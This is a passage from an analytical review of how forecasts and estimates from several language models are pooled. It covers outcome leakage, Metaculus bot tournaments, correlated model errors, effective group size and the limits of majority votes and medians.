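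The gap between cloud and local models was much smaller on the later questions. The mean of the local models had a Brier score 35.8% higher than the mean of the cloud models on the 208 questions, but 8.9% higher on the 94 later questions. Part of this change could come from the different set of questions, so Douven repeated the comparison on the 48 later questions within the original 208 and found a gap of 13.4%.

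Douven concludes that much of the cloud models' apparent skill was knowledge of the outcomes. That seems right, but it does not show that small models forecast about as well as large ones. On the later questions, both groups did worse than a constant forecast of 50%. Neither had access to news, so both had little relevant information, and results this poor are weak evidence about which group forecasts better.

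Useful information existed at the time. On the 208 questions, Manifold's prices at the start of August 2025 scored 0.132, against 0.266 for the mean of the fifteen models. In Schoenegger and colleagues' study, the models had come much closer to the human crowd. Douven attributes this difference to the human forecasters, since traders in a market bet repeatedly and react to one another. The models' conditions also differed, because Schoenegger and colleagues gave theirs a background text for each question and some of those models could search the web.

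Leakage can also mislead a designer choosing a rule. A model that has memorized an outcome is confident and correct, so rules that give weight to confidence score better on old questions. In Douven's cloud group, the log-odds mean trailed the ordinary mean by 0.033 on the 208 questions and by 0.048 on the later ones. The difference is small but in the expected direction.

Asking models to ignore what they know does not reliably fix the problem. Metaculus cites a study that measured a 52% gap in Brier scores when researchers asked models to pretend not to know the outcomes. Web search adds another risk, because an agent tested on an old question may find an article that reports the result. One developer quoted in Metaculus' *Strategy Advice from AI Forecasting Bot Makers Spring 2026* saw far better scores in such tests than in live forecasting.

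### Pooling in live tournaments

Metaculus runs tournaments in which bots forecast events that have not happened yet, so the outcomes cannot leak to the bots. Surveys after each tournament show how developers pool forecasts.

Most prize-winning developers of forecasting bots pool several forecasts. In the last quarter of 2024, thirteen developers whose bots had scored above average described their methods to Metaculus, and 76% of them had called a model repeatedly and taken a mean or median. *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026) reports that 86% of the 29 prize winners from autumn 2025 who responded, or about 25 people, pooled several forecasts. Metaculus's own bots each collect five forecasts from their model and submit a pooled result.

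The best bot of late 2024, pgodzinai, used something like a trimmed mean. Its developer, Phil Godzin, collected three forecasts from GPT-4o and five from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, dropped the two most extreme and averaged the other six. It is unclear from Metaculus's description whether he dropped one from each end, which can change the average. If the eight forecasts were 3%, 5%, 20%, 22%, 25%, 28%, 30% and 35%, the average would be 21.7% after dropping the lowest and the highest, but 26.7% after dropping the two furthest from the others, 3% and 5%.

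The bot's success is weak evidence about the value of trimming in any case. Godzin suspected that it helped more to have the model forecast related questions together, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to about 100%. Many competing bots produced probabilities that did not.

When Metaculus pools several bots into a team, it takes the median of their forecasts for yes/no questions. For multiple-choice questions, it takes the median for each option and rescales the medians to add up to 1, since they may not do so otherwise. For numerical questions, each bot submits a whole probability distribution, and Metaculus averages the distributions.

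Developers disagree about the log-odds mean. In the spring of 2026, one recommended an equal-weight average of log-odds from three or four cheap models made by different companies. Another had placed 20th in the autumn with a simple committee of models, then added log-odds averaging, a step that pushed forecasts further from 50%, and several other features. The bot fell to about 63rd, and its developer blamed untested complexity, but with so many changes at once it is impossible to tell which one caused the drop. A third developer had Claude Opus combine the forecasts and found this no more reliable than a plain median.

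### Whether pooling still helps

The survey evidence has become less favourable to pooling. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus found that developers who pooled several forecasts scored 1,799 points higher on average than those who did not (95% interval 1,017 to 2,582). That difference is large relative to the winner's adjusted score of 6,256. But it came from only 19 questionnaires, and developers who pool may also be more careful in other ways.

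By the spring of 2026, pooling forecasts was no longer associated with higher scores. Among 41 bots in Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, those that pooled several forecasts scored slightly lower, but the correlation (r = −0.19) could easily be due to chance (p = 0.236). Combining different models instead of repeating one made no clear difference to scores. Bots that pushed their forecasts away from 50% tended to score lower (r = −0.30), but this correlation was not significant either.

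This is poor evidence that pooling has stopped working. If nearly everyone pools, as the autumn winners did, the comparison depends on the few who don't, and they may differ in many other ways. Newer models may also gain less from repetition. In Metaculus's analysis of early 2025, Wilson and Bash quote a developer who considered multiple runs useful for catching errors but less important than before.

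A more direct test is to pool finished bots and see how the score changes with team size. Metaculus did this for late 2024 and found that the top bot, pgodzinai, scored 29.0 alone, while the median of the top two bots scored 28.4 and teams of three to ten scored between 25 and 27. However, Metaculus ranked the bots on the same questions it used to score the teams. The top bot was probably somewhat lucky on those questions, which would have inflated its solo score.

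Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* avoids this problem for the 2026 tournament. Metaculus ranked 173 bots on one set of questions, then pooled the forecasts of the best ones on 99 other questions that ten professional forecasters had also answered. The score compares the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to the outcomes that occurred. A score of zero means equal accuracy, and −5 means the bots typically gave the outcome about 5% less probability than the professionals did (for instance, 57% instead of 60%).

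The top bot alone scored −4.51. Teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, and the team of four scored best. The differences between those team sizes are well within the noise, so the results don't show which size is best. They do suggest that a second strong bot is worth adding, even though many of these bots already pool several forecasts internally.

Beyond ten bots, the team's score declined as Metaculus added lower-ranked bots, then levelled off at around fifty. The median gave little protection here because the weaker bots were no longer a minority. In a team of 173, they make up most of the group, so the middle forecast is one of theirs or close to it. Metaculus suggests that future tests should look for strong bots that complement one another instead of adding the next bot on the leaderboard.

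## Errors that models have in common

Agents that share an error can agree closely and still all be wrong. The estimates alone cannot distinguish such a group from one that agrees because it is right.

### What every rule passes on

Write t for the true value, c for the common error on a question, and eᵢ for agent i's own error. Agent i then reports

xᵢ = t + c + eᵢ.

Suppose agent i reports t + c + eᵢ, where t is the true value, c is the error all agents share, and eᵢ is the agent's own error. The mean of the reports is t + c + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n. Averaging can shrink only the last term, because t + c is the same in every report. The median report is t + c plus the median of the agents' own errors, because adding the same amount to every error does not change their order. A trimmed mean drops the same agents whatever the value of c, so it also includes c in full.

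The same holds for the geometric median, where c is a list of numbers. Adding c to every report leaves the distances between the reports unchanged, so the geometric median also shifts by c.

Shared multiplicative errors also carry over to the combined estimate. If every agent estimates a weight at 60% of what it otherwise would have, the mean and the median also fall to 60% of their original values. With an odd number of agents, any shared error that keeps the estimates in order changes the median in the same way it changes each estimate. For example, if every agent rounds its estimate up to the next hundred, the new median is the original median rounded up to the next hundred.

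Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, derive the same limit and point out that it does not apply to methods that use information beyond the reports. For example, a designer with a record of past questions may notice that the agents' estimates are usually 20% too low and correct for it. Platt scaling and learned weights work this way. But a correction can only remove a pattern that repeats across questions. When Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted one to questions with known answers, it removed the models' overall bias but left their question-by-question errors as large as before.

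### How many estimates a group is worth

The common error differs from question to question, and the error correlation r measures how much of the agents' total error it makes up. Suppose each agent's error has variance σ² across questions and any two agents' errors have correlation r. The variance of the sum of n errors then consists of n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of rσ². Dividing by n² gives

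variance of the mean = σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n = σ²(r + (1 − r)/n).

The mean of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of estimates:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

Nine agents whose errors have a pairwise correlation of r = 0.6 are equivalent to 9/5.8, or about 1.55, independent agents. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this ceiling for panels of model judges. At r = 0.6 the ceiling is 1.67, so adding more agents to the first nine would help little, however many were added.

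For the median, only the agents' own errors matter to the comparison with the mean. If those errors are normal, the median of nine has 1.50 times the variance of the mean in the independent part and the same variance in the common part. Converting both into effective numbers gives:

| Error correlation r | Mean of nine agents | Median of nine agents | Ceiling for any number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
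| 0 | 9 | 6 | none |
| 0.3 | 2.65 | 2.40 | 3.33 |
| 0.6 | 1.55 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.11 |

When agents' errors have a correlation of r = 0.6, the median's variance is only about 3% higher than the mean's, compared with 50% higher when the agents are independent. At high correlations, the median protects against outliers while adding little variance, mainly because pooling reduces variance so little with either method.

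The effective number leaves out any error that stays the same across questions, because a correlation measures only how errors vary around their averages. If all the agents share an average error of b, the expected squared error of the mean is

b² + σ²(r + (1 − r)/n).

A group whose estimates run 10 too high on average has b² = 100 however many agents it contains. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's main experiment, all 15 language models overestimated on average (though for five of them this could be chance), so pooling the models did not reduce the average bias.

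That experiment also gives the clearest measurement of r for open-ended quantities. The 15 small and mid-sized downloadable models answered 529 Fermi questions about 350 times each. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in powers of ten and separated each model's average error on a question from the scatter of its answers around that average. In the typical model, the average error accounted for 90.6% of the variance. Taking the geometric mean of thirty answers from one model reduced the error by 1.7% in the typical case and 5.4% at best, compared with a single answer. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if the answers had fallen evenly on both sides of the truth.

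These thirty agents were independent in the sense that, on a given question, one agent's deviation from its model's average did not help predict another's. But their answers were all drawn from a distribution centred on the wrong value.

Using different models helped somewhat. Single answers from two different models correlated at 0.59, which makes thirty such answers worth 1.65 independent ones. Teams that mixed five similarly accurate models had errors 6.6% lower than teams made up of only one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than the best single-model team that could be formed from its members.

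### Five copies of one model

The formula assumes that every pair of agents is equally correlated. Real groups often contain a cluster of highly correlated agents, and then the median can do worse than the mean.

Suppose the true value is 50. One model, sampled five times, returns 70 each time. Four other models return 50, 52, 48 and 51. The median is 70, because the five copies make up more than half of the nine reports. The mean is 61.2. A trimmed mean that drops one report at each end gives 61.9, and one that drops three at each end gives 64, so more trimming makes the result worse here.

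The result depends heavily on how often the designer samples the mistaken model:

| Copies that say 70 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2 | 51 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 51.5 |
| 3 | 58.7 | 52 |
| 4 | 60.1 | 61 |
| 5 | 61.2 | 70 |

Each added copy moves the mean a little. The median barely changes with the first three copies, then jumps by 18 over the next two. A designer who tests with three copies could conclude that the median handles the problem well, and then make it fail by raising the sample count.

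A simple remedy is to reduce each model's samples to one value, such as their median, and then take the median of those values across models. In the example, the five models contribute 70, 50, 52, 48 and 51, and the result is 51 however many copies there are.

If the copies always make identical errors and the five models' errors are otherwise independent, with equal variance and no bias, the average correlation over the 36 pairs of agents is 10/36, or 0.28. The plain mean of all nine agents is then worth 2.8 independent estimates, while the mean of one value per model is worth 5. The ceiling of 1/r therefore applies to rules that treat all agents alike, and a rule that uses information about which agents belong together can sometimes do better.

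The two-stage median gives the best model no more influence than the worst, so it is less accurate than an ordinary median if the repeated model is right and the others share a mistake. It is also easier to attack, because corrupting three of the four agents whose models supply only one sample is enough to push the result arbitrarily far, whereas an ordinary median of nine reports withstands four corrupted ones.

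It is harder to decide what counts as one model, because separately trained models can make correlated errors. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) list shared training data, shared design and a shared foundation model as reasons why models' errors coincide. They trained several kinds of conventional prediction programs on the same Californian house prices, and every pair had positively correlated errors. When they trained eight copies of one program, leaving a different input out of each, the errors still correlated moderately to strongly. Agents that differ only in a detail of the prompt or in one piece of evidence may have similarly correlated errors.

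A model's developer is a poor predictor of which other models share its errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers classify how pairs of sentences relate, and recorded whether each answer was right or wrong. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Pairs of models from the same developer were barely more correlated (0.44) than pairs from different developers. The three most correlated pairs were all from different developers, with the highest correlation (0.60) between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pooling estimates by developer would limit the influence of many copies of one model, but it would leave most of this correlation in place.

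### An error correlation of 0.77

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found that three language models made strongly correlated errors in probability forecasts. Spiro gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the title and background of Metaculus questions that had resolved between 2019 and 2025, and asked each model for one probability for each of 568 yes/no questions. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) and correlated the errors of each pair of models across questions. The correlations were 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77.

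Leakage does not seem to drive the result. Spiro flagged 154 questions on which all three models were correct and more than 95% confident. Without those questions, the average was 0.78. Spiro concludes that the models behave like "a single oracle with noise".

Correlated errors do not by themselves show that forecasters have anything in common, because each error is the forecast minus the same outcome. When an event happens, every error is zero or negative, and when it does not, every error is zero or positive. This produces a correlation even between unrelated forecasters.

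Suppose two agents choose probabilities at random, without looking at the question or at each other. Let their forecasts have a variance of 0.04, a typical distance of 20 percentage points from their average, and let half of the events happen, so that the outcome has a variance of 0.25. All that the two errors share is the outcome, so their covariance is 0.25. Each error has a variance of 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29. The correlation is

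0.25/0.29 = 0.86.

Two entirely unrelated agents would thus score higher than Spiro's models. The general formula shows why the figure is hard to read. With forecasts p₁ and p₂ and outcome o,

Cov(p₁ − o, p₂ − o) = Var(o) + Cov(p₁, p₂) − Cov(p₁, o) − Cov(p₂, o).

Agreement between forecasts raises the covariance of their errors, and skill lowers it. Even two agents who know the exact chance of every event have perfectly correlated errors, because their forecasts are identical, although neither has made a mistake. For example, events to which they both give a 70% chance still don't happen 30% of the time, and both forecasts are then off by the same amount.

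Spiro's other results can be used to calculate how far apart the models' forecasts were. The difference between two agents' errors equals the difference between their forecasts, because the outcome cancels. Each model's error variance is its Brier score minus the square of its average error. These variances and the correlations between errors imply that GPT-4o and Claude differed by about 25 percentage points on a typical question (as a root mean square), and that Gemini differed from each of them by about 29, which are large gaps if the models are regarded as a single oracle.

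The models' average errors are better evidence of common error. On average, all three models put the probability of "yes" too high, GPT-4o by 12 percentage points, Claude by 7 and Gemini by 14. The correlation of 0.77 does not include this shared bias, because correlations are calculated from deviations from the average. Taking the mean of the three forecasts leaves a bias of 11 points.

The human crowd on Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. This also shows that the models' errors were not all bad luck. Some of the gap probably comes from news that people could follow and the models could not look up.

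Spiro puts the effective size of the three-model group at about 1.3, but the formula gives 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or 1.18. Either number is easy to misread, because much of the variance that the forecasts share may be chance in the outcomes, which even a crowd of fully independent and perfectly informed forecasters could not remove.

A better test would compute the correlations separately for events that happened and events that did not. The outcome is constant within each group, so it can't inflate the correlation. Some correlation would remain even among good forecasters, because they would all be surprised by the same events.

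Fortuna and Bertalanič ran the equivalent check for Fermi estimates. Agents that ignore the question will guess too high on small quantities and too low on large ones, so their errors can correlate because they are measured against the same true value. All 15 models showed a mild version of this pattern, typically switching from overestimates to underestimates near two million. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend, the models' average errors per question still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. A wrong answer key would also give every agent the same apparent error, but removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers made little difference. The evidence for a large common error is therefore much stronger for Fermi questions than in Spiro's data.

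### What the human figure measured

Spiro compares the 0.77 with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for humans and concludes that the models' errors are three to five times as correlated as human forecasters' errors. The human range comes from a 2014 article by Mannes, Soll and Larrick on selecting small groups of experts.

*The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, an earlier manuscript by the same researchers (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), used about 31,700 estimates of quantities such as temperatures, distances, prices and weights, and some 28,000 forecasts of economic indicators by professional economists. All of these are numerical estimates, and none concern yes/no outcomes.

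Numerical estimates can follow the truth closely. People who guess distances between cities give larger numbers for longer distances, so most of the variation in the true distances does not appear in their errors. When the outcome can only be 0 or 1, however, even a good forecast leaves a large error.

Keck and Tang (2020), in *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity*, measured human error correlations on both kinds of task. When 152 people estimated the dates of 40 historical events, the average correlation between two people's errors was 0.07 to 0.18, depending on their instructions. When 98 people gave probabilities for the results of 48 football matches, the average correlation was 0.79 to 0.90, higher than for Spiro's models. Keck and Tang measured the football errors against probabilities implied by betting odds, not against match results, but all the errors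 again share a benchmark. We can't tell whether people's or models' errors are more correlated unless both answer the same questions and their errors are measured the same way.

Keck and Tang mainly wanted to lower the correlation. They told some participants to rely on intuition, with a few seconds per answer, and others to reason carefully. For pairs with one person from each group, the correlation fell to −0.03 on the dates and 0.41 on the football matches. Asking every agent to reason may raise it instead. When Kohli had all nine models reason step by step before classifying the sentences, their average error correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46. Keck and Tang's result came from mixing two approaches, which Kohli's experiment did not try.

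### When disagreement helps

An identity that Krogh and Vedelsby published in the 1990s connects disagreement to accuracy without using correlations. For the mean x̄ of n reports and any true value t,

(x̄ − t)² = average of (xᵢ − t)² − average of (xᵢ − x̄)².

The left side is the squared error of the mean. The right side is the average squared error of the agents minus their disagreement, which is the average squared distance of their reports from the mean. The identity follows from writing each error as xᵢ − t = (xᵢ − x̄) + (x̄ − t), squaring it and averaging over the agents. The cross term vanishes because the deviations from the mean add up to zero.

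For Spiro's models, the identity gives a more useful summary than the correlation does. Their average Brier score was 0.175. The differences between their forecasts imply a disagreement of 0.026, so the mean of the three forecasts would have scored about 0.150. Claude, the best of the three, scored 0.161. Averaging would have been a modest improvement on using Claude alone, even though the models' errors had a correlation of 0.77.

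By the identity, the squared error of the mean can never exceed the agents' average squared error, but that of the median can. In the example with five copies, the agents' average squared error is 223 and their disagreement is 97, so the squared error of the mean is 126. The median is 70, and its squared error is 400, which is above the agents' average.

Disagreement is not valuable in itself, since it may only mean that the agents are less accurate. *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, which calls the identity the "diversity prediction theorem", compares two groups of three. The errors are 12, −14 and 3 in the first group and 0, −2 and 1 in the second, so the mean of each group is off by a third of a unit. Disagreement is 116 in the first group and only 1.6 in the second, but the extra disagreement only offsets much larger individual errors.

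An error that all the agents share doesn't affect how much their estimates disagree. Adding a constant c to every estimate shifts the mean by c and leaves each estimate's distance from the mean unchanged. A system that bases confidence on close agreement will therefore assign the most confidence when the agents' individual errors are small, however large their shared error is.

### Choosing five forecasts from five models

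The identity implies that, of two equally accurate agents, the one that disagrees more with the rest is the better one to add. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic looked for this effect in 113 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025. They used GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that they had trained further on forecasting questions. Each model made three forecasts per question from prompts that included news search results.

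The researchers compared the models' forecasts directly to see which models agreed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities move apart. It does not involve the outcome, so it avoids the problem with Spiro's correlation. The forecasts from GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while those from Grok 4 and the retrained model were further away.

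Aitchison and colleagues then tested how best to divide five forecasts among the five models. They scored all 101 possible teams with at most three forecasts from any one model. They combined each team's forecasts using a weighted mean, limited to between 5% and 95%, and used a logarithmic score that gives 0 points for a forecast of 50% and 100 for certainty in the right answer. The best team had two forecasts from the retrained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

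To measure how hard each model was to replace, the study compared the best team with the best team that excluded that model. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, and excluding the retrained model lowered it by 0.6. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1 points each. Grok 4 ranked only third when the models forecast alone. Since the individual scores were within a few points of one another, its disagreement with the other models is a plausible reason for its value to the team.

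The effect is small, however. A forecaster would gain about 1.7 points by raising the probability of the right answer from 80% to 81%. Aitchison and colleagues report no confidence intervals. As a rough guide, if replacing Grok 4 typically moves the pooled forecast by four percentage points, the score changes by about 8 points in either direction on a question where the team gives the right answer a probability of 70%. Over 113 questions, the average change would have a standard error of about 0.8, so a difference of 1.7 would be suggestive at best. Aitchison and colleagues consider the ranking of the models robust and the exact sizes only indicative, but without intervals the ranking is uncertain too.

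The researchers chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, which adds to the doubt. The best of 101 teams will usually have had some luck. Only 40 of those teams exclude Grok 4, so the best team without it had fewer chances to be lucky. Under this definition, removing a model can also never improve the best team's score, so even a useless model that happened to be in the winning team would tend to look slightly valuable.

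The design favours mixed teams in two other ways. The limit of three forecasts per model rules out a team of five forecasts from one model, so the finding that the best five-forecast team never relies on a single model was certain in advance. The scoring also uses the average of a model's three forecasts even when the team is supposed to contain only one of them, so a mixed team benefits from more than five forecasts. The best team draws on twelve, while a team split between two models draws on six.

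In a separate test without the three-forecast limit, Aitchison and colleagues tried a fine grid of weights for three models at a time. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most 0.6 points over the better of the two, whereas adding the retrained model gained about 2.7. The best mixture gave the retrained model 56% of the weight, Gemini 3 Pro 26% and GPT-5 18%. These weights also come from the test questions, so some of the gain is probably luck. Choosing the team on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half would show how much of the gain remains.

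## Majority votes among models that make the same mistakes

A vote works best when the agents that are right give the same answer and the wrong votes are split among different answers. If many models make the same mistake, the wrong answer can win no matter how many models vote.

### Counting votes for numbers

Before a system can count votes, it has to decide which answers are the same. Under exact matching, 0.5 and 1/2 are one answer only if the system first converts both to a standard form. A more lenient system rounds the answers or sorts them into bins, and the choice can decide the winner. Suppose seven agents report 48, 49, 51, 52, 70, 70 and 70:

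| Method | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | three for 70, one for each other answer | 70 |
| Round to the nearest ten | four for 50, three for 70 | 50 |
| Bins 40–49, 50–59, 60–69 and 70–79 | two, two, none and three | 70–79 |
| Median | none | 52 |

Four of the seven agents gave estimates within 4 of one another, but exact matching counts these as four different answers. Grouping the estimates into bins still separates them, because a bin boundary falls at 50, whereas the median doesn't require bins.

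The vote's answer of 70 is not necessarily worse. If the question is a calculation with one right answer, three agents are unlikely to reach exactly 70 through unrelated mistakes. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes a case where the correct answer wins with only 20% of the votes because all the other answers differ. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes voting among repeated attempts as the standard approach in competition mathematics. Guesses of a weight or a price are different, because good guesses also vary and agents may agree only because they tend to give round numbers.

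Votes can also tie. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026), the top answers tied in 7.5% of runs on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest with whole-number answers. The study's rule for breaking ties can favour small numbers.

On short scales, the vote and the median tend to give similar results. Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o score each text five times from 1 to 5 and compared the pooled scores with human scores. The correlation was 0.647 for the vote, 0.648 for the median and 0.666 for the mean. They attribute the mean's higher correlation to the fact that it can take values such as 4.5 when the model's scores are split between 4 and 5.

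### Why results about votes apply to medians

With an odd number of agents, the median and the vote agree on yes/no questions, and on any numerical question the median is above a value c exactly when a majority of the agents report more than c. For example, the median of seven price estimates is over 20% too high exactly when at least four of the estimates are. Any limit on what majority votes can achieve therefore also applies to the median.

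### Five models and 65,000 software packages

Hirsch, Raab and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs*, used a vote to find software that contains or depends on cryptography. They gave five locally run models the names, descriptions and dependencies of 65,295 Fedora Linux packages. A package counted as relevant if at least three models said yes. All five gave a usable answer for 63,529 packages, and 8.2% of their votes were yes.

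If each vote had independently had an 8.2% chance of being a yes, the number of yes votes per package would have had a variance of 5 × 0.082 × 0.918, or about 0.378. The observed variance was 1.17, about 3.1 times as large. In survey statistics this ratio is called the design effect, and it measures how much correlation inflates a variance. Dividing the five votes by 3.1 gives about 1.6 independent votes. The earlier formula for the effective number gives the same result with a correlation of 0.52, but here the correlation is between votes, not errors.

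That difference matters because models also vote alike when they are right. Five perfect models would always agree, so the calculation would count them as one vote. It would count five models as five votes if they ignored the package and voted yes at random 8.2% of the time. Counting the perfect models as one vote is defensible, since four more add nothing to the first, but counting the random ones as five shows that the measure doesn't account for accuracy.

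Models with independent errors could also produce the observed variance. Suppose 6% of the packages are relevant, and each model says yes to 87% of those and to 3.2% of the rest. The yes votes then have a variance of 1.17, and the calculation again gives 1.6 independent votes. Yet a single model would be wrong on 3.8% of packages and the majority on only 0.14%. Applying the same formula to the models' errors instead of their yes votes gives 4.7 independent votes. The figure of 1.6 therefore probably understates how many independent votes the five models were worth.

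The real models, however, shared errors. Hirsch and colleagues checked 390 packages by hand, 65 for each possible number of yes votes. If errors were independent, as in the example, about 99% of the checked packages with three or more yes votes would have been relevant, but only 74% were. The five models are probably equivalent to somewhere between 1.6 and five independent votes, but we can't determine the number from the variance of the votes.

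On the hand-checked sample, the vote first had an F1 score of 0.72, below the best single model's 0.77. F1 combines the share of flagged packages that are relevant with the share of relevant packages that the system flags. After Hirsch and colleagues adapted the prompts to each model, the vote scored 0.86 and the best model 0.84. They used the same 390 packages to improve the prompts and to measure the result, so both later scores are probably somewhat too high.

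Kohli's estimate that a panel of nine is equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges avoids the problem with raw votes because it is calculated from the judges' errors. When all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. On the main dataset, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single judge (71.8%). On two other datasets, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, though a designer without the right answers would not know which judge was best.

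### When both models are wrong

On questions with several possible answers, a cleaner test of shared mistakes is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Suppose two models answer four-option questions and their errors are unrelated. They agree on 81% of all questions if each is right 90% of the time, but on 33% if each is right half the time. On questions that both get wrong, they agree a third of the time in either case, so their accuracy no longer affects the measure.

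Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, applied this test to answers from two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032, most with ten options | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 with four options | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance would predict. Two Helm models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two models are related.

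In a regression on HuggingFace, sharing a developer raised the rate at which two models agreed by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often. Choosing the most accurate models for a vote therefore tends to select models that make the same mistakes.

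The questions may explain part of the effect of accuracy. Strong models make most of their mistakes on hard questions, and Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others and that better models may be more likely to choose them.

In their third dataset, 20 models scored how well résumés fitted job descriptions, from 1 to 10. The gaps between each model's scores and a human's had a typical correlation of about 0.65 across models. These scores are closer to the numerical estimates that systems pool with a median, but they provide a weaker test because all the gaps are measured against one benchmark, as the errors in Spiro's data were.

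Exam questions may also exaggerate how often models make the same mistakes. *FinExam-10K* (2026) found that on a typical hard finance question, 92% of the wrong votes went to one option, compared with about 61% expected by chance. It points out that examiners build wrong options around plausible mistakes, so models can agree on a wrong answer without sharing an internal cause. In *Mind's Eye* (2026), a visual puzzle test, wrong answers on the two tasks examined were spread roughly evenly across the options. An open question about a price has no prepared wrong answers, so the rates of agreement found on exams may not apply to it.

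Shared mistakes affect a majority vote in the same way whatever their cause. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, which the paper presents as a sign that the group "knows" the answer. This is weak evidence of knowledge, since at least one of 15 models guessing at random on four-option questions would be right 98.7% of the time.

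### A floor under the error rate

The test of shared wrong answers is useless on yes/no questions, where two wrong answers are always the same. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, instead model how often errors coincide. They use a Gaussian copula, which links events through hidden, normally distributed scores without changing the probability of each event. In the simplest version, model j has the following score on a question:

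Zⱼ = √ρ · U + √(1 − ρ) · Vⱼ

U is the same for all the models and represents roughly how easy the question is. Vⱼ is random variation specific to model j. Both follow the standard normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between two models' scores. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold τ, chosen to match its error rate. For an error rate of 20%, τ is −0.84.

Once U is fixed, only the models' own luck varies, so their errors are independent. In a very large group, the share of models that err settles at the probability of an error given U. The scores are then centred on √ρ · U, so more than half of the models err exactly when √ρ · U is below τ. With Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the vote's error rate approaches

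Φ(τ/√ρ).

If each model is wrong 20% of the time, the floor is:

| Correlation ρ of the hidden scores | Error rate with unlimited voters |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.3 | 6% |
| 0.6 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 19% |

Turkmen and colleagues prove that, when yes and no are equally likely to be right, no other rule that uses only these votes can do better. The minimum error rate also applies to medians of numbers. If each agent has a 20% chance of overestimating a price by more than a tenth, and ρ is 0.6, the median of any number of agents will be too high by more than a tenth at least 14% of the time.

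Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, derived the same floor and measured ρ using 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models checked factual claims, mathematical solutions, code and answers to trick questions. For pairs of openly available models from different families, ρ averaged about 0.6. For repeated samples of one model, the median ρ was 1.00, so a vote among them gained almost nothing. These values are not comparable with Kohli's 0.39, because the correlation between hidden scores is higher than the correlation between the yes/no errors they produce.

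Correlation alone does not create a floor, though. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as more voters are added, the error rate of a majority vote approaches the share of questions on which a typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose models are right 99% of the time on easy questions and 60% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. Their errors have a correlation of 0.23, so by the earlier formula no group is worth more than 4.3 independent estimates. Yet a vote of 101 such models would be right on about 98% of the hard questions, and larger votes would approach 100%. The Gaussian copula always produces a floor because it assumes that some questions are hard enough to mislead most models. That assumption seems realistic, but it does not follow from the correlation.

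### Choosing which models vote

Turkmen and colleagues choose models by mutual information, which measures how much a set of answers reduces uncertainty about the truth. Their greedy method starts with the most informative model and keeps adding whichever one contributes the most new information. They don't just pick the most accurate models because that would give the best group of a given size only if the models' errors were independent, and the errors are correlated.

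They tested it on medical exam questions and on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, after turning each question into two yes/no questions, one with the right answer and one with a wrong one. They estimated the information from 80% of the data and measured error rates on the rest:

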